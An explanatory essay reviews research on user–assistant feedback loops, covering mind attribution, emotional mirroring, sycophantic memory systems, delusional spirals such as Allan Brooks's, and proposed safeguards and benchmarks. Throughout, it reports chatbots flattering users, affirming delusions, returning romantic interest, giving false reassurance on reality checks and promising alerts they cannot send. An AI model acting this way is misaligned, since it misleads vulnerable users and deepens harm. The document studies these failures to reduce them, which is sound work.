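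People are probably more likely to grow attached to an assistant if they treat it as something that knows, wants or feels, which researchers call mind attribution. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied it across 23,400 simulated conversations, in which language models played both the user and the assistant. They gave each simulated user a short description of one of 13 characteristics, then counted how many of the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind.

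Nine of the 13 characteristics raised that share. Attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned and to want reassurance, had the largest effect, raising it by 13.4 percentage points. Extraversion raised it by 12.1 points and an unmet need for company by 10.2. The assistant's social style had little effect. Instructions to be sycophantic led the assistant to present itself more often as having a mind, but the simulated users did not attribute a mind to it more often. Memory raised mind attribution with only some of the models that played the user.

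As in other studies with simulated users, these results are better evidence about language models than about people. The measure also counted questions such as "What do you think?", which people ask out of habit. When Yan and colleagues left out messages that asked for the assistant's view, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half, though both remained significant. Results also varied a good deal with the model that played the user. The researchers offer the study as a source of hypotheses for research with people.

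One such hypothesis is that a person's needs influence attachment more than the assistant's manner does. The human evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people did respond to manner, since they felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant, and that its effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties. People may feel understood without believing that the assistant understands them. A trial could separate the feeling from the belief by asking people how understood they feel and whether they think the assistant has feelings. It could also measure their attachment anxiety before assigning them to an assistant.

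Another hypothesis is that memory makes an assistant seem more like a person, but only to some people. In the simulation, the assistant received five mundane facts, such as the user's working hours, and nobody told the simulated user about them. A real user might react more strongly when an assistant asks, unprompted, how a hospital appointment went.

### What people gain from support

Much of this research is about possible harm, but people use assistants for support because it often helps. Suh and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness for a time, especially when users felt heard. They also cite a review in which chatbots designed for mental health reduced depression and distress, although the long-term effects are uncertain. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who wanted an AI and got one found the conversation more enjoyable and empathetic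 than people who talked to a stranger did. People who wanted a human but got the AI did not find the conversation more empathetic than people who talked to a stranger did, even though the AI's replies to both groups scored equally on an automated measure of empathy. So the benefit seems to depend partly on whether people wanted help from an AI.

Assistants also remove some obstacles to talking. Participants expected an AI to be less judgemental than a person. They wrote about 29 words per message to the AI and 21 to a human listener. The AI wrote 57 words per message in return, compared with 15 from the human listeners. Many of those listeners presumably had only five minutes and an unfamiliar problem, so this comparison favours the AI. But a person who can't sleep at three in the morning may have no human listener, and in that case it is fairer to compare the AI with having no one to talk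 to.

Short-term relief doesn't reliably lead to lasting improvement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people felt better right after sycophantic conversations than after neutral ones, but there was no difference in overall emotional well-being. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness over time, while chatting with a highly supportive AI did not.

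The evidence on coaching is similar. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and others, which found that people readily follow an assistant's personal advice but that it doesn't improve their well-being. Advice can still be useful without changing a general well-being score. If an assistant helps a woman plan a call to the dentist and she finally makes it, a questionnaire about life satisfaction won't record that benefit.

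### Calming distress or matching it

Chat logs suggest that assistants sometimes calm distressed users and sometimes match their mood. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Minh Duc Chu and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 conversations shared by users of companion chatbots. They found that the chatbots mirrored users' expressed emotions and gave consistently affirming replies. In a 2025 study of how people use Claude for support, Anthropic found that users' messages became slightly more positive during a conversation. The company cautioned that it had measured language in single conversations, not lasting changes in how people felt.

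These findings are compatible, because a reply can echo someone's sadness in its first sentence and still leave them calmer by the end. The samples also differ. People share conversations that are funny, moving or alarming, so the companion logs probably contain more strong emotion than usual, whereas Claude's users were mostly seeking advice from a general-purpose assistant.

A rise in positive language doesn't prove that the assistant calmed anyone. People tend to start such conversations when they are most upset, and most would feel somewhat better half an hour later whatever they did. Some also end with thanks, which makes the last message more positive than the first. A comparison group that wrote in a diary for the same length of time would help separate the assistant's effect from ordinary recovery.

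Mirroring is just as hard to interpret. In the 981-person trial, both ChatGPT and its users showed more emotional engagement in personal conversations than in the others, but the assigned topic would raise emotion on both sides even if neither responded to the other. To detect mirroring, a researcher has to check whether the assistant's tone follows changes in the user's tone within one conversation. GPT-4o-mini's replies did follow the user's level of paranoia in the simulated conversations about a missed lunch, and in the 19 logs from people with delusions, chatbots returned romantic interest soon after users expressed it. In both cases following the user made matters worse, but the first was a simulation and the logs came from people who had been harmed.

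Labels such as "empathetic" or "validates feelings" don't show whether a reply intensifies the user's emotion, which is the difference that matters most here. Suppose the teacher writes that she is so angry with her colleague that she can't eat. The assistant could reply that anyone would be furious and that he clearly has no respect for her. Or it could say that it sounds like a miserable day and ask whether she has eaten anything since lunch. Both replies validate her feelings, and the classifiers in the 981-person trial could reasonably have given them the same label, but only the first adds to her anger. Researchers would learn more by rating whether each reply raises, maintains or lowers the intensity of what the user has just expressed, and then checking the user's next few messages.

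Even that would cover only the conversation. Researchers could test whether people can still manage their own feelings alone, as in the tests of healthy coupling, by asking them to go without the assistant for a few evenings after several weeks of use and checking whether they cope as well as they did before they started using it. In the trials described here, participants reported how dependent they felt while the assistant was still available.

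## What can interrupt a harmful loop?

A loop can grow only if the user and the assistant each influence the other, so weakening either influence enough will stop it. Deleting a chat or taking an evening off lowers the current strength of a belief or feeling, but it can build up again if the user and assistant go on influencing each other as before. The assistant's own earlier messages also shape its replies. In the chat logs of people with delusions, this was the strongest influence, so removing flattery alone may not be enough.

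### Limiting what the assistant takes from the user

A memory profile can carry a user's mistake into later conversations and leave out the assistant's objection to it. Bensal and colleagues tried three repairs to Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic of the memory systems they tested. In the first, they warned the model that its notes about the user might contain opinions or misconceptions. In the second, they had the system take notes on the assistant's messages as well as the user's. In the third, they replaced the notes with a short prose summary of both sides of the conversation.

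The middle columns of the table show how often a model switched from a correct answer to the user's misconception. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of recalling long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Moral questions | Science and medical questions | Recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning about the notes | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
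| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and didn't make the system more forgetful, but models that could read the whole conversation switched on only about 6% of the moral questions. The repairs also have flaws that would matter over months. When Mem0 took notes on both sides of the conversation, it tended to record the assistant's correction as part of the user's view, so the profile of the woman with the tablets might say she believes both that they are safe with alcohol and that they aren't. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate.

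True memories can mislead too, so removing mistaken ones won't solve the whole problem. Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a test in *MemAdapter* that used only accurate memories relevant to the question. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it, and every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory. In their example, the user is a cardiologist. The assistant should use that fact to decide how technical to be, but not to favour the user's preferred treatment when the patient's results support a different one.

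Ning and colleagues' method has the model work out what each memory could and couldn't justify in various situations. The model then writes an instruction for the current question and checks its draft answer against that instruction. For the schoolteacher, a note about the photocopying dispute could help the assistant follow her story but not serve as evidence of her colleague's motives. They report consistent improvements on three benchmarks. However, the extra steps make each reply slower and more expensive, and the method was tested on set questions rather than with people who came back week after week.

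An assistant can also use what it knows about the user to resist the loop. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and feeling unreal. GPT-5 and two smaller models each talked to these simulated users for 34 turns. A separate program scored each user message from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled delusion-related posts. In ordinary conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by about 0.021 per turn. When the researchers added the user's latest score to the model's prompt at every turn, the score fell by 0.019 per turn. The trend reversed in much the same way with the smaller models.

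This resembles replacing a partner who matches distress with one who counters it. But the users were simulated, and the same score was used both in the treatment and as the main measure of success, so a reply that merely changed the subject could have lowered it. Shimgekar and colleagues didn't measure whether the cautious replies were helpful. A company that used the method would have to estimate its users' mental state from their messages, which users might reasonably object to.

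In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that researchers who studied 38 students for two weeks suggest some simpler measures. Developers could flag replies that agree too much, or let users turn down personalisation in long conversations. The study didn't test either idea.

### Getting the assistant out of its own pattern

In Luthra's experiments, corrections in the middle of a conversation wore off within a few turns, although the models criticised the same claims correctly when given them alone. One remedy is to have the claim judged without the conversation's history. A user can ask about it in a new chat with memory turned off, or a company could automatically send only the claim to a second model.

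The text given to a reviewing model may matter more than which model is used. Gemini went along with Allan Brooks's story when given part of his transcript to continue, but not when he asked about his discovery in neutral terms. Presenting the claim as someone else's may also help. Luthra tried six scenarios in which the model was talking to another AI agent instead of a person, and the model examined the claims more critically.

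Asking the assistant to review itself looks less reliable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Gemini models, tests an instruction that makes the model check the user's claims and decide whether to challenge them before it answers, but the whole conversation is still in the model's context during this check. When Moore and colleagues replayed real logs to GPT-5.4 in DelusionEval, longer reasoning reduced delusion-related replies by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A Qwen model often used its reasoning to justify playing along. In one case, it reasoned that it wasn't really sentient but could be "alive" within the story.

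None of these experiments put a separate reviewer into people's long conversations and measured what they believed afterwards. A reviewer would add cost and delay, and it would help least with private matters. It could point out that Brooks's mathematics was wrong, but it would have only the teacher's account of her colleague.

Training against sycophancy may prevent the first bad reply, but an assistant also needs to recover after giving one. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* tests this with a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. An older version of GPT-5 encouraged him. The researchers then sent five models a new message from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. The earlier replies appeared as the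 model's own. People rated the new replies for risk and safety, each from 0 to 3.

A model can stop agreeing with a user even after a long history of agreement. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.26 and 0.12, and their safety scores rose as the history got longer. These two models often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed when they stopped agreeing.

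The experiment can't show which part of the models' training made the difference. The researchers collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and Lee never responded to those replies. Luthra's results are a reason to check whether such a recovery would last through Lee's next ten messages.

### Warnings, breaks and other people

A warning is meant to make the user less impressionable. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, only a few of the users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled. Real people may pay less attention to a warning. The best evidence from people is for a stronger measure, disclosure and rebuttal, which undid the effect of GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories. A permanent line of small print saying that the assistant can make mistakes is unlikely to be as effective.

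Users can also change how they ask. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites work by Dubois and others in which phrasing a message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, examined the same idea with three models by keeping each prompt's content the same and varying whether it was phrased as a question, a statement, a belief or a conviction. The teacher could ask "What might explain this?" instead of writing "He does it on purpose." This is easy, but people have to remember to do it when they already feel sure.

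A break gives the user time to calm down, but it doesn't change the text in the chat. In the two-variable model with the stronger coupling (b = 0.35), the user and the assistant are both at 13.3 after 20 steps. If the user then stays away for five steps, her feeling fades by 30% per step, while the assistant's side stays at 13.3 in the saved chat. Starting a new chat with memory turned off sets the assistant's side to zero.

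| | User's level at the start | Five steps later |
|---|---|---|
| No break, same chat | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| No break, new chat | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Break, same chat | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Break, new chat | 2.2 | 1.4 |

A user who returns to the same chat after a break soon regains much of the feeling she had lost. Taking a break and then starting a new chat works far better, but even then the feeling has begun to grow again by the fifth step, because the coupling is as strong as before. The multi-week trials described earlier varied the assistant's style or the topic of conversation. None randomly assigned people to take breaks, so they don't provide a good estimate of how long a break should last or whether people would return to the same chat.

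Other people can supply information that neither the user nor the assistant has. The head of the teacher's school might know that her colleague has been covering someone else's lessons. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to a stranger also made people more inclined to choose a human listener next time. But those participants weren't in a delusional spiral, and when Brooks was in one, some of his friends were drawn in.

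Clinicians are in a better position to notice a harmful loop. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports on a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that recommends routinely asking patients about their chatbot use. Asking would take a few minutes of an appointment, but it can help only people who already see a clinician.

### Safeguards already in use

In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks during long sessions. That October, it reported that clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. The clinicians' comparison is evidence of better replies, but it doesn't show whether users' beliefs changed or whether the reminders worked.

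California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires break reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. The reminders must also say that the chatbot isn't human. A New York law requires companion apps to tell users at the same interval that they aren't talking to a human, but doesn't require them to suggest a break. A reminder every three hours would have appeared at most 100 times during Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, and it wouldn't have changed the false reassurance he got whenever he asked for a reality check.

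A company's support staff can interrupt a loop if they recognise one. According to Adler, when Brooks wrote to OpenAI about the harm he had suffered, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected, the next reply encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. Adler recommends better staffing for such cases and giving chatbots an accurate list of their features so they don't promise to alert people they can't reach.

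### Testing whether a measure works

Tests of single replies are easy to run and repeat, and some models fail even those. The *JAMA Psychiatry* researchers concluded that every version of ChatGPT they tested responded badly to psychotic prompts at a clinically unacceptable rate. But a test without any conversation history can make a model look safer or less safe than it is in a longer conversation. Such a test would have missed most of the danger GPT-4o posed to Lee, as well as the stronger safety responses that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave later in the conversation.

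Scripted conversations also give the model a conversation history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives fifteen models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Using identical messages makes the comparison fair, but the user gets worse regardless of the model's replies. The script therefore excludes the assistant's influence on the user, the half of the loop that an intervention most needs to improve.

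The scoring can also hide slow changes. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), another scripted benchmark, a language model reads the whole conversation so far before it judges a reply. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the judging model sees the previous three turns and rates only the latest exchange, so it could miss a gradual drift in which no reply is much worse than the one before. However, *Lost in Delusion* scores empathy separately from safety, which helps distinguish an assistant that corrects people kindly from one that lectures them.

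Simulated users can respond to what the assistant writes. In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, one language model plays the user and another scores the assistant's replies for nine kinds of behaviour. Moore and colleagues report that every model tested on Spiral-Bench reinforced delusions to some extent. Simulated users can help find failures quickly, but they may give in to a correction, or ignore one, for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

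Tests also usually reach a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, rather than the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with prompts from Spiral-Bench. An app may add instructions and memory that the API lacks, so a safe result from one doesn't guarantee a safe result from the other.

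Human raters' notes from this audit show how hard some replies are to classify. Kirgis and colleagues quote one rater who thought GPT-5 had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Another first took GPT-5's elaborate language for encouragement, then found on a second reading that the model kept repeating the same content. Automated scoring would need to handle such cases, and in DelusionEval the automated judge agreed only moderately with people after correction for chance (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect).

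The advantage of replaying logs, as DelusionEval does, is that real people wrote the user's side. But the test can't show how the person would have responded to the new model's reply, and it leaves out memory profiles. The researchers also replaced people's names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles, which may have looked odd enough to reveal that the conversation was a test. Missing product features may also help explain why GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than the original chatbots had.

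Only a field trial can show what happens to users. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a serious spiral during a trial and that a new safeguard halves the risk. Researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most universities could not run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so by introducing the safeguard to a random half of them first. Smaller trials could measure more common outcomes, such as confidence in a disputed belief or willingness to hear the other side of an argument.

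A trial should also follow people who stop using the chatbot. If a safeguard annoys someone into switching to a more agreeable one, the first company's records will show that a worrying conversation ended, but not whether it continued elsewhere.

### User choice and its limits

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who studies these cases, warns in a news report reposted by Slashdot that someone with a delusion will most likely withdraw if told straight away that they are completely wrong. This is a good reason for assistants to correct people carefully, as the safer models did with Lee, but a weak reason to agree with them. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that a warm assistant can still change people's minds, though few of those participants probably had delusions.

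An assistant can also become too resistant to correction. Suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at updating its answers rationally, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) states. If the woman with the tablets comes back with a newer leaflet that allows a glass of wine, the assistant should change its answer. Tests of any safeguard should therefore include cases where the user is right.

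Restricting memory also has drawbacks. In the experiments by Bensal and colleagues, accurate notes helped models correct their own mistakes. Even an assistant that remembers every fact may lose the tone or habits that its user likes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends that tests of memory filters measure both safety and how much of this personalisation survives.

The best argument for leaving these decisions to users is that only they know what they want from a conversation. A novelist may need an assistant that stays in character as a paranoid detective, and a widow may want an hour of comfort without challenging questions. Both understand what they are getting. Checking every user for signs of delusion would also intrude on many people who have none, and would sometimes interrupt them by mistake.

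The argument for limits is that a loop can change the preferences that the choice depends on. Many people prefer a sycophantic assistant even when they don't find its advice more useful. Companies that compete for users have little reason to make their assistants less agreeable than their rivals' assistants. The conversation can also affect people who never chose it, such as the teacher's colleague, who may face a formal complaint because of advice that hardly considered his side.

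Some limits on how far an assistant adapts to its users would give them more of what they ask for. Brooks repeatedly asked the chatbot whether his discovery was real, and a rule requiring it to answer honestly would have respected his request better than its encouragement did. This suggests that users should control the assistant's tone, its memory and how often it volunteers disagreement, but that no setting or long conversation history should change its answer to a sincere question of fact.

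Users could also set limits for themselves in advance. While calm, the teacher might tell her assistant to ask for her colleague's side whenever she brings him up, and to stop discussing him after ten at night. When she is furious, she may want to switch these limits off. A one-day delay before the change took effect would leave the decision with her and give her a night's sleep to reconsider it.
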